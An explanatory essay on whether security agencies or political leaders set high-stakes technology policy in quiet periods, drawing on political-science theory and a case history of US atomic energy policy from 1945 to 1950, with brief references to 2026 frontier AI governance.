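# Who makes high-stakes technology policy between crises: security agencies or political leaders

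## The claim and how to test it

High-stakes technology policy is the rules governments use to try to control technologies that could kill many people, expose state secrets or give a rival a military advantage. They determine who may own enriched uranium, how strong commercial encryption may be, which laboratories may handle dangerous pathogens and which countries may buy advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In the last few years they have begun to cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the rules come from security agencies, permanent government bodies whose main task is defence, intelligence, law enforcement or the control of sensitive exports. Others come from political leaders, meaning the head of government, that office's staff and the legislature.

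According to a common account, security agencies write high-stakes technology policy in quiet periods, the years between crises in a given field. In this account, political leaders step in after a crisis, change the policy and leave new institutions in place.

The intuition is that agency officials have staff, secret information and time, while political leaders have authority but very little attention to give each issue. Glennon (2014), in *National Security and Double Government*, gave the example of a member of Congress who must have a ready answer on both arming Syrian rebels and taxing medical devices. Members of Congress could read about the government's surveillance programmes only in a secure room, without their staff and without taking notes. Under those conditions most people would defer to the experts. A crisis changes this balance by involving the public. A Cato Institute essay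 on threat inflation describes American power as so widely spread among branches, committees, agencies and private groups that the status quo usually continues until a crisis or war unifies public goals.

It is less certain that leaders defer because they lack information. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of civilian deference to the US military, compared two decisions made under very different conditions. In both, the president first opposed what the military wanted, but civilian leaders eventually adopted it. The study concluded that civilians choose to defer, regardless of their access to information. If so, an agency that has long controlled policy between crises may keep that control only as long as leaders are content to let it.

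No single author has set out the whole account. It combines theories of delegation, about what happens when elected leaders hand decisions to an agency that knows more and may want something different, with theories of political attention, about why policy stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. Research on security has rarely connected the two. Wirls (2015), in *U.S. National Security as a Policy Regime*, found only twelve articles in *Policy Studies Journal* between 2001 and 2014 that touched on military or security policy at all, four of them about homeland security.

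Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, comes closest to stating the common account. He asked why Barack Obama kept most of George W. Bush's security policies after campaigning against them. His answer was that a network of several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies makes most of the key decisions, and that presidents mostly ratify them. This is a strong form of the account's first half, which concerns quiet periods. On the second half, which concerns crises, he held nearly the reverse. He argued that emergencies built the network's power because they require speed and secrecy that legislatures and courts cannot supply. Only evidence from crises can therefore distinguish his view from the common account.

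### The people and bodies involved

The president heads the executive branch of the US government but personally chooses few of the people in it. Glennon put the number at 3,000 to 4,000. In the Department of Defense and related agencies in 2004, political appointees held 247 of 668,000 civilian posts. To steer the officials they did not choose, presidents rely on the National Security Council, a committee of the president and senior cabinet members that Congress created in the National Security Act of 1947. Snyder, in an Army War College publication, calls the council system the main way presidents orchestrate security policy. Glennon counted about 175 people on the council's own professional staff, some of them on loan from the agencies they help to oversee.

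Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, does most of its work in committees. Committee members hold hearings, demand documents and rewrite bills before the full chamber votes. Many bills get no further than committee. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Committees also resist losing authority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Democrats won both chambers that month, some incoming chairs lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions.

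The security agencies that matter most for technology are the Department of Defense; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones; the Federal Bureau of Investigation; and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports. Civilian regulators are a separate group that includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors; the National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research and attaches conditions to the money; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, which tests frontier AI models.

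### Four kinds of rule, and who can undo them

How long a policy lasts depends heavily on its legal form.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Anyone within its terms | Congress, by a new statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies | Any later president, alone; Congress, by statute; courts, if it exceeds the president's powers |
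| Agency rule | An agency, using a power that a statute gives it | Companies and individuals within its terms | The agency, by a new rule; Congress, by statute; courts, if it exceeds the agency's powers |
| Voluntary agreement | The government and whichever companies sign | Nobody, in law | Any signatory, by walking away |

Statutes are the hardest to pass and to remove. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto bills that Congress passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists both as limits on what the new Congress can do about AI from January 2027. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, which is short of 60 in the Senate and short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

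An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 told them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties, and only Congress can alter the statutory definition of AI. But presidents can still use orders to pursue goals that Congress has rejected. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and cut off certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The order could not itself void any state law.

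Agency rules bind private parties and can carry penalties. An agency must usually publish a draft and take comments before a rule takes effect, and must follow the same steps to withdraw it. Military and foreign affairs functions and most export controls are exempt, so BIS can move much faster than a civilian regulator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and so depends on the goodwill of its signatories. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its commitments, including internal controls on models and outside audits. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

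### The four predictions

An intervention is a statute, executive order, direct instruction or veto by which political leaders set or overturn policy. Hearings, committee votes and voluntary agreements do not count. Under this definition, the common account makes four predictions, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. Agencies originate policy in quiet periods. What matters is who put forward the option that became policy, since the signature at the bottom is a poor guide. Glennon describes officials who draft the bills that members of Congress introduce, and the presidential directives that then instruct those same officials. A run of quiet-period policies that began in the White House, in Congress, with a civilian regulator or in a company would count against this prediction. The evidence has a bias: a president's signature is usually public within days, while the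 agency memorandum behind it may stay secret for decades.

2. Leaders' interventions cluster after crises. "After" means within two years, because statutes are slow. Major statutes and orders in quiet periods would count against the prediction, and so would crises that leaders met with nothing. In a field where crises arrive every few months, every act falls within two years of one and timing alone proves nothing. There the intervention must also address what happened.

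3. The interventions change the course and do not merely ratify it. The comparison is between the policy that leaders adopted and the position that the agency held before the crisis. A statute that grants what the agency had already requested is ratification, even if it passes amid great drama. The distinction matters in practice: the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed of Trump's foreign policy that he got results only where important groups in the foreign policy establishment already shared his goals.

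4. The resulting institutions last. A lasting change is a new body, power or duty that survives ten years, or a change of party in government, with its powers intact. An office that keeps its name and loses its powers has not lasted. Repeal, revocation or a lapse would count against the prediction. For recent cases the verdict is provisional, since a body founded shortly before an election may survive the change of party only because the new government has not yet got round to it.

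In each field of technology, a prediction holds if most of the major decisions fit it and fails if most contradict it. If the decisions are split, the result is mixed. Major decisions are those that created, moved or removed a binding restriction, a licensing system or an oversight body.

### What counts as a crisis

A crisis is a sudden, publicly known harm or near-harm, such as a reactor accident or a series of letters carrying anthrax. This definition does not depend on how much attention leaders gave the event. If a crisis were instead defined as whatever sent presidents and legislators into emergency session, the claim that leaders step in after crises would be true by definition. It would also exclude accidents that leaders ignored, which are the cases that could refute the second prediction.

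Political scientists have met the same difficulty with the "focusing event", John Kingdon's term for something that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Kingdon included disasters, symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of policy makers. Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad and that most later work had kept only the sudden, unpredictable event. An earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998), found that interest groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it, and that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. That does not mean they changed policy.

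Defining crises by events has the drawback of excluding slow dangers. Crowell & Moring wrote that a June 2026 presidential order on testing frontier models seemed to be a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. A growing risk is a good reason to act, but under this definition the order counts as a response to a crisis only if a particular harm or near-harm came first.

### Two awkward classifications

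White House staff are the first group that is hard to classify. The National Security Council staff is a permanent institution with expertise and secrets, and Glennon puts it inside his network of officials. But its members work for the president, who can replace or ignore them, so the rule is to count them with the leaders. If council staff devised a policy in a quiet period, the first prediction fails under this rule but would hold under Glennon's, so such cases need flagging. Cabinet secretaries and other agency heads count with their agencies, unless they were carrying out a direct instruction from the president. Some people hold posts in both groups. In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his White House AI czar as well, as Defense One reported. Clayton's acts count under whichever office he was using at the time.

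Civilian regulators are bureaucracies with the same advantages of staff and time as security agencies. If one of them originates a policy in a quiet period, that counts against the first prediction as worded, though it would support the weaker claim that permanent officials of some kind govern between crises. A body counts as a security agency if security is its main task, whichever department houses it, so BIS is a security agency and CAISI is a civilian body, though both belong to the Commerce Department. A single policy can involve both civilian bodies and security agencies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the president's June 2026 order has the Treasury run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and gives the NSA, a security agency, the job of deciding which AI models are capable enough to fall under a voluntary testing scheme.

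### Rival explanations

Three other accounts could explain the same history. Leaders may dominate in quiet periods as well as after crises. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* objects that the president "has ample power and control as well", and cites policies on Iran, Israel and Cuba that the White House led in reality as well as in appearance. Legislatures may control agencies without visibly intervening, because officials don't propose what they expect a committee to punish, and outsiders can mistake this restraint for independence. Or companies may set the terms for both leaders and agencies, as they seemed to in May 2026, when the White House abruptly cancelled the signing of an earlier, nearly identical draft of the June order after what Lennett calls an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures.

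## Why agencies might govern between crises

Presidents and legislatures can overrule any agency that depends on them for money and legal authority. If agencies still set policy for years at a time, there must be reasons why leaders leave that power unused and why a crisis prompts them to use it. Political scientists have proposed several explanations, but they developed most of them by studying diplomacy, consumer protection, transport or the federal budget, and very few by studying technology.

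### Routines and bargaining

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, criticised analysts for explaining foreign policy as if each government were one rational person who picks the best move. He offered two other ways to explain the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962. In both, permanent organisations play a large part in decisions that presidents announce.

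A large agency can act only if thousands of people coordinate their work, so it trains them in standard operating procedures. Procedures for related tasks make up a "program", such as a plan for bombing airfields, and an agency has only a few of these ready at any time. Allison's rule of thumb was that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today. Leaders choose among the agencies' programs but can seldom get one that nobody has rehearsed, and they rely on the same agencies for the facts they use to choose.

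His best example is an air strike that President Kennedy never ordered. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" strike on the Soviet missile sites. Air Force planners began from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, which also covered airports, storage depots and the guns facing an American naval base. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so wide bombing seemed necessary. In the second week, a closer look showed that the missiles took six days to move, which made the small strike a real option. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade. He had been giving the problem nearly all his attention. If an agency can narrow a president's options that far even then, a crisis may give leaders less control than the common account implies.

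Senior officials in these organisations also bargain with one another, and can produce a policy that none of them intended. On 4 October 1962 officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba. The Air Force and the CIA spent much of the next ten days arguing over whose pilots would fly, and the flight that found the missiles took place on 14 October, with Air Force pilots flying CIA aircraft. Allison and Halperin (1972) developed this part of the theory. According to Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, they held that senior officials care most about the health of their own organisation, which depends on its influence, missions and capabilities. On this reasoning, an export licensing office will resist a plan that moves licences to another department, even if its staff like the rest of it.

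Allison allowed for sharp change, which he considered more likely when an agency suddenly has money to spare, has been short of money for years, or has failed dramatically. After a failure, outsiders demand change, staff resist it less, and people committed to reform replace some of those in charge. This comes close to the second half of the common account. However, Allison presented these claims as tendencies, and Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of his models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that the models needed substantial reformulation.

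### Fire alarms

Routines explain why an agency's policy stays the same, but not why Congress tolerates it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that Congress watches agencies more closely than it seems to, using a method that takes legislators less effort than looking for violations themselves. Under this "fire alarm" method, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then waits for complaints. The alternative is a "police patrol", in which legislators do the searching. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its tools as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings.

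Legislators have good reasons to wait for complaints rather than routinely review agencies' work. Routine reviews take time, and most of what they turn up bothers no voter. A complaint comes from someone who already cares, so the legislator who fixes the problem gets the credit, while the complainant and the courts bear much of the cost. A committee that holds no hearings on an agency for years may be satisfied with its work. Officials may also behave well enough to avoid complaints because they know an angry company could go to its senator.

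Later researchers found more patrolling than the 1984 argument implies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) noted that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concluded that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. The 1984 argument fits foreign policy better, where most oversight has consisted of hearings after a scandal or crisis, according to Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out*.

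Fire alarms work badly for secret technologies because someone outside the agency has to notice the problem. A chip company that loses an export licence knows about it and can hire lobbyists, but a person whose messages the NSA secretly collects does not know, and neighbours of a laboratory rarely know which pathogens it holds. When only the agency's own staff could raise an alarm, Congress can infer very little from a lack of complaints. If McCubbins and Schwartz are right, agencies should have the most freedom in fields like surveillance and less in export controls.

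### Limited attention

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly because leaders can attend to only a few issues at once. Government can handle thousands of issues at a time because each has its own small group of officials, committee members and companies. While an issue stays with these specialists, they share an understanding of it and policy changes in small steps. Occasionally something pushes the issue up to the president and the full Congress. Newcomers see it differently, their interest attracts more interest, and policy changes a lot in a short time. Then leaders turn to something else and the new arrangement settles. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

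Their best-known evidence comes from budgets. If yearly spending decisions were the sum of many small, independent pressures, the annual percentage changes would form a bell curve. With colleagues, they collected the annual changes in dozens of categories of US federal spending from 1947 onwards. The real distribution has a much taller peak near zero than a bell curve, fewer moderate changes and many more extreme ones. They concluded that governments underreact to new information until the pressure overcomes the resistance, and then overreact. Researchers have since found the same shape in other countries' budgets.

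This is good evidence that policy moves in bursts but weak evidence about who causes them, because the distribution does not show whether leaders or agencies made each large change, or whether a crisis came first. A war, a new majority in Congress or a young programme growing from a tiny base would all produce extreme values. Wirls had a similar reservation about most theories of policy-making, which he said describe how decisions come about but not whom the process favours. He argued that military policy is biased towards hawkish choices and has more potential for volatility than other fields. If he is right, many of the bursts in security policy should go in the direction that defence agencies already wanted.

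### Proposals that wait for an event

John Kingdon studied where new policy comes from when a burst occurs. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health or transport. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Specialists spend years working out proposals and getting colleagues used to them. Meanwhile, problems gain and lose attention, and elections change what is politically possible. A disaster or a new administration then opens what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which leaders are looking for something to do. Advocates attach a proposal they already have to the problem of the moment, and anyone who starts drafting after the disaster will probably be too late.

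Kingdon also argued that presidents and members of Congress have the most influence over which subjects the government takes up. The remedies come from career officials, congressional staff and academics, who work mostly out of public view. A president can therefore demand change after a crisis and then sign a plan that an agency wrote years earlier. This would look like presidential intervention, but the president would be approving what the agency already wanted.

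According to *Principals with Agency*, the creation of US Cyber Command followed this sequence. In 2006 the military's Joint Staff wrote a strategy that treated cyberspace as a place to fight wars and stressed the benefits of offensive capabilities. The Bush White House kept the civilian Department of Homeland Security in charge of national cybersecurity. In autumn 2008 spying software got into classified systems at an American base in the Middle East. Military officials, especially those who had worked at the NSA, lobbied for a command devoted to cyber operations. Defense Secretary Robert Gates created one and put the NSA's director in charge, which gave the military the means to carry out its 2006 strategy on a large scale.

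An event can also help one part of an agency against another. Special operations troops made up 68 per cent of the Americans killed in action when the United States invaded Grenada in 1983. Congress later gave these forces their own command and a civilian office in the Pentagon, over the objections of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and without President Reagan's support. Although Congress made the change, many of the ideas behind it came from active and retired special operators.

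### Double government

Glennon's theory adds a reason leaders would go along with the agencies even when they have time to object. He took the phrase "double government" from Walter Bagehot, who in 1867 distinguished the "dignified" parts of the British constitution, which win the public's loyalty, from the "efficient" parts, which do the governing. In Glennon's version, the president, Congress and the courts have become largely dignified on national security, and the network of several hundred officials he describes has become the efficient part.

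Officials who underestimate a threat are blamed after an attack, while those who exaggerate one face few consequences, so they tend to advise doing more. A president who rejects that advice takes the blame alone if something goes wrong. Legislators and judges face the same choice with less information. Each of them has a reason to approve what the officials recommend, so the theory does not depend on a conspiracy. Their approval gives the officials a legitimacy they could not claim for themselves.

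This arrangement also limits the officials. If they repeatedly and openly defied elected leaders, the public would notice who was governing, so they have to stay within what leaders can defend. Glennon saw this as maintaining an illusion. But when officials limit themselves to what a president could defend in public, the president already has some control over policy.

### A numerical illustration

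An example with invented numbers shows how much control that might be. Suppose policy lies on a line from 0 to 10, where the president wants 3 and the agency wants 8. The president's loss is the distance between the actual policy and 3. Overriding the agency would bring policy to 3, but the time, quarrels and risk of blame would be as bad for the president as a loss of 2 points. The president will therefore accept a policy as high as 5, because the loss exceeds 2 points only beyond that. The agency knows this and sets policy at 5. More generally, if overriding is as bad as a loss of *c* points, the agency can set policy at 3 + *c*, up to its own ideal of 8.

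During a crisis, the president will override any policy more than 0.5 from his preferred 3, because staff now have time for the issue and the public wants to see somebody take charge. The agency can therefore keep policy no higher than 3.5. If it stays at 5, the president overrides it and sets policy at 3. Once attention fades, the threshold for an override goes back to 2 and policy returns to 5, unless Congress has written the crisis policy into law.

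| Situation | Cost of overriding | Policy | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 2 | 5 | No intervention |
| Crisis, agency gives way in time | 0.5 | 3.5 | The agency changes its own rule |
| Crisis, agency is too slow | 0.5 | 3 | An intervention |
| Attention fades, no statute | 2 | 5 | A slow return to the old policy |
| Attention fades, statute in force | 2 | Where the statute fixed it | A lasting change |
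| Quiet period, very costly to override | 5 or more | 8 | No intervention |

The quiet-period rows raise the strongest objection to the common account. When policy is at 5, nobody has intervened, and an outsider would credit the agency with it. Yet the president's wishes have moved policy three points from the agency's ideal, while the agency has moved it only two points from the president's. When policy is at 8, the agency does govern alone, but the outsider sees the same thing. The agency wrote the adopted option in both cases, so both would support the prediction that agencies originate policy in quiet periods.

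The example also bears on when presidents intervene. An agency that knows the president's limit never provokes an intervention. Presidents intervene when the agency misjudges the limit, and misjudgements are most likely when the limit moves suddenly, as it does in a crisis. Interventions could therefore cluster after crises even if leaders had a great deal of influence the whole time. Real officials know the limit less exactly than the agency in the example. A cautious agency head who is unsure of the limit may stay well below it, which would give the president still more silent influence.

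### Silent control and chosen officials

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran made this objection in 1983 with evidence from the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection. In the late 1970s the commission brought ambitious cases against whole industries, and in 1979 and 1980 Congress responded with hearings and new legal limits. Weingast and Moran argued that the commission had been doing what its overseers wanted all along and got into trouble because the overseers changed, whereas the usual reading was that Congress had neglected a runaway agency for years before finally acting. Earlier members of the Senate subcommittee in charge of the commission had wanted an activist regulator, but by 1979 most of them had left, and their successors disliked what the commission was doing. The mix of cases it pursued also tracked the subcommittee members' voting records.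 In their account, the subcommittee's power over budgets and careers had kept the commission in line without open punishment.

Terry Moe replied in 1987 that this account left out the president, who appoints the commissioners, and gave too little weight to the agency's own resources. The wider dispute has been hard to settle. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observed that one side assumed that officials systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, and the other that oversight is enough to deal with the problem. A Senate subcommittee can read about the commission's cases in a newspaper, but a committee that oversees an intelligence agency depends heavily on what the agency tells it. Officials who expect their actions to stay secret have less reason to anticipate anyone's wishes, so silent congressional control is less plausible for the NSA than for a consumer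 regulator.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner disputed Allison's theory by pointing to the president's power over the agencies. Presidents choose agency heads, decide who attends important meetings and can dismiss people who obstruct them. Krasner argued that bureaucrats can make policy only where the president is not paying attention, and that presidents pay attention to what they value. He also thought the theory was bad for democracy, because voters who believe the bureaucracy made a decision have no reason to punish the leader for it.

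Krasner's point about attention does a good deal to support the view that agencies govern. Presidents have time for few of the things they value, and if agencies govern whenever the president isn't paying attention, they govern most technology policy most of the time. His point about appointments is stronger, but appointees change once in office. A cabinet secretary needs the loyalty of the department's staff and gets most of the relevant facts from them, so even a close ally of the president may soon be arguing the department's case.

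### Civilian deference to the military

If leaders defer because they lack information, they should defer less when they have other experts to consult. *Principals with Agency*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, tested this on three subjects. The military had a near-monopoly on expertise in special operations, while civilian leaders could consult other agencies, companies and independent specialists on cyber operations and nuclear weapons. The military's preferences, or those of the relevant part of it, prevailed on all three.

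The nuclear case is the most telling, because President Obama cared about the subject and had announced that he wanted fewer nuclear weapons and less reliance on them. During the 2010 review of nuclear policy, he rejected the first draft as too traditional, and an official who had written his doctoral dissertation on reducing nuclear arsenals took over the drafting. Obama leaned towards a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or something close to it. Gates, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and the general in charge of nuclear forces opposed it, and Obama proposed a vaguer compromise about the weapons' "fundamental role".

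After a second review began in 2011, the president's staff named specific numbers of weapons and asked what each would mean for targeting, rather than waiting for the military to present options. The military's analysis showed that it could cover every necessary target with fewer warheads than a new treaty with Russia allowed. The commanders still refused to endorse cuts in public unless Russia made similar ones, and the review ended without any cuts. In 2016 Obama asked for an analysis of a smaller force of land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Ash Carter at first refused to supply it, and Obama eventually gave up both the smaller force and the promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

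The study identifies the military's political standing as the most likely explanation. It cites the journalist Fred Kaplan's account that Obama feared losing the Joint Chiefs' support for other changes he wanted. In the numerical example, that risk is one of the downsides of overriding the agency.

The study's selected cases are all ones in which the military got its way, so they cannot show how often that happens, and the study mentions other decisions in which civilians overruled the generals. On first use, Obama also faced opposition from cabinet members and allied governments, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played only a minor part in the decisive meeting. The cyber case is weaker because its evidence of what presidents wanted comes largely from public statements and strategies. The study treats the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in 2009 as a break with a defensive policy that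 Bush left intact, but David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the sabotage programme had begun under Bush. A president who approves secret attacks while publishing a defensive strategy may be concealing his preference rather than deferring to anyone.

The finding may not apply to civilian security agencies either. Overruling generals is politically risky partly because the public trusts them. Few voters have heard of BIS, so a president can probably overrule it with less risk.

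### Telling deference from anticipation

Internal drafts are the most direct evidence, because they can show what an agency wanted before it considered what leaders would accept. If the early drafts sit near 8, the final policy is at 5 and the memoranda in between discuss the White House's likely reaction, then the agency was anticipating leaders' objections. If the first draft is adopted unchanged, deference is more likely, though the drafters may have made concessions before they began to write. The nuclear draft that Obama rejected in 2010 shows what an agency preferred and that the president changed the policy, which the published review alone does not make clear.

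Options that one person proposed and another blocked are also useful, because they show who gave way. Carter's refusal to supply an analysis is evidence of agency power even though no policy changed. So is a list with only one workable option, which Obama's staff believed the military had given him on Afghanistan. A president's refusal of an agency's request is evidence of presidential power, and it may leave just as little public trace.

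A change of leader offers a way to test, without secret papers, whether an agency is anticipating the leader's reaction or governing alone. Suppose a new president wants 6 and, as before, will override the agency only if policy is more than 2 away. An agency that had been anticipating at 5 will now move to 8 without any order, while one already governing alone at 8 will stay there. Weingast and Moran used this method on a Senate subcommittee. Glennon starts from the continuity between Bush and Obama, which by the same test favours deference.

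A change of president can be a misleading test of who makes policy, because a new president also brings new agency heads, and because two presidents may want the same thing whatever they said as candidates. The test works best in the period soon after the inauguration, before any new crisis. Historians can check the result for atomic energy against a large declassified record, but most of the internal papers on AI chips and frontier models are still secret, so the change of president in January 2025 is some of the best evidence available.

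## Atomic energy in the United States, 1945 to 1980

The US Army built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, officials hid the programme's spending in the budgets of several agencies, and four committee chairmen approved the money on behalf of Congress. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed the technology to the public and forced political leaders to decide who would control it. Hiroshima counts as a crisis here, although the US government inflicted the harm.

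### The War Department's bill and the McMahon bill

Months before the atomic bombing of Japan, War Department lawyers Kenneth Royall and William Marbury began drafting atomic energy legislation, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They worked with the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised on atomic policy. An EBSCO research guide traces some of their ideas to the government's wartime science office. On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced.

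The May-Johnson bill would have put all sources of atomic energy under a commission, given its administrator very broad authority, and severely limited the president's power to dismiss him or the commissioners. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified that such powers were necessary. A few leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts. But the Nuclear Museum reports that the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed it. Many objected to military control and wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over. They organised, lobbied Congress and recruited Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, to help.

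Senators disagreed over which committee should handle the bill. Several feared that sending it to Military Affairs would suggest that atomic energy was only for war. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, won the support of the Republican Arthur Vandenberg for a special committee and became its chairman. Meanwhile, Truman privately withdrew his endorsement of the bill, even though the Secretary of War was presenting it as the administration's own. According to the Congressional Research Service, he feared that the bill strengthened the military at the expense of the president's authority.

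McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December that put a civilian agency in charge, with commissioners whom the president could remove. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that the bill's first version represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists. Groves objected to its weak security provisions, the small role it gave the military and its transfer of atomic weapons to civilian custody. His side won some concessions in committee, especially after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senators added a Military Liaison Committee, which the new agency had to consult on weapons. The officers on it could not veto a decision, but they could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president.

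Truman signed U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) on 1 August 1946. The act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which would own all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber of Congress, to oversee the AEC.

The War Department had the expertise, a finished draft bill, the president's public support and good relations with the military committees of both chambers. Its bill still lost to one that a new senator introduced more than four months after Hiroshima. This is hard to reconcile with Kingdon's view that people who start drafting after a disaster are usually too late. Although the military had prepared for the policy window, it had not planned for opposition from its own scientists.

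### The hydrogen bomb decision

For three years the Joint Committee was fairly passive. Then, on 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American officials expected. The United States had lost its monopoly, and its cities would soon be within reach of Soviet atomic bombs.

The next question was whether to start an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. A fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the explosion could be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) claimed that his memorandum to his fellow AEC commissioners after the Soviet test had started the debate.

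The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Oppenheimer, about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members present endorsed it. Six wrote that the United States should never produce the weapon, because it could become a tool of genocide and the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against building it. But in the same report the committee called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and urgent studies of how to produce more fissionable material.

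The AEC's commissioners split three to two over the Super. Their chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman their joint memorandum in November 1949 (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). He and two colleagues advised against the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. The commissioners asked for an early decision because the Joint Committee was about to act. Some of its members had just returned enthusiastic from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and McMahon, now the committee's chairman, planned a special meeting within weeks.

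McMahon also wrote to the president. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he accused the Super's opponents of inconsistency for calling it uniquely terrible while also saying that ordinary atomic bombs could do its job. By his figures, it would take 143 of those bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might. He added that the AEC had long planned to have a Super by about 1958, and that nobody in authority had protested. On 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Defense Secretary that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be "intolerable" and that it was imperative to determine whether the weapon could work.

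Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council and decided on 31 January 1950. In a letter to Lilienthal (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*), he told the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. His instructions were very close to what the Joint Chiefs had requested.

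The order to determine whether the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, was feasible sounded like a limited step. But Oppenheimer's committee had already explained that only building and exploding one could show whether it worked, so in practice the order was an order to build one. On the same day, Truman called for a wider review of American strategy. The paper that proposed this review, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether the feasibility programme would prejudge more fundamental decisions.

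The AEC was run by civilians, but it counts as a security agency because its main work in 1949 was making bombs. It was legally responsible for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled it and adopted another security agency's position. The Joint Committee did much to set his timetable. York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct.

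### A committee that governed in quiet years

Starting in late 1949, the Joint Committee became perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. It is the strongest counterexample to the claim that agencies govern between crises, because it gave legislators the information, staff and time that usually only officials have.

The 1946 Act obliged the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". In practice, members learned of plans while the AEC was still considering them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. The committee had about 20 staff, while most committees were allowed ten. Other members of Congress were told much less. Senator Stuart Symington spent years on the Armed Services Committee but did not learn how many atomic weapons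 the military had or where it kept them until after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

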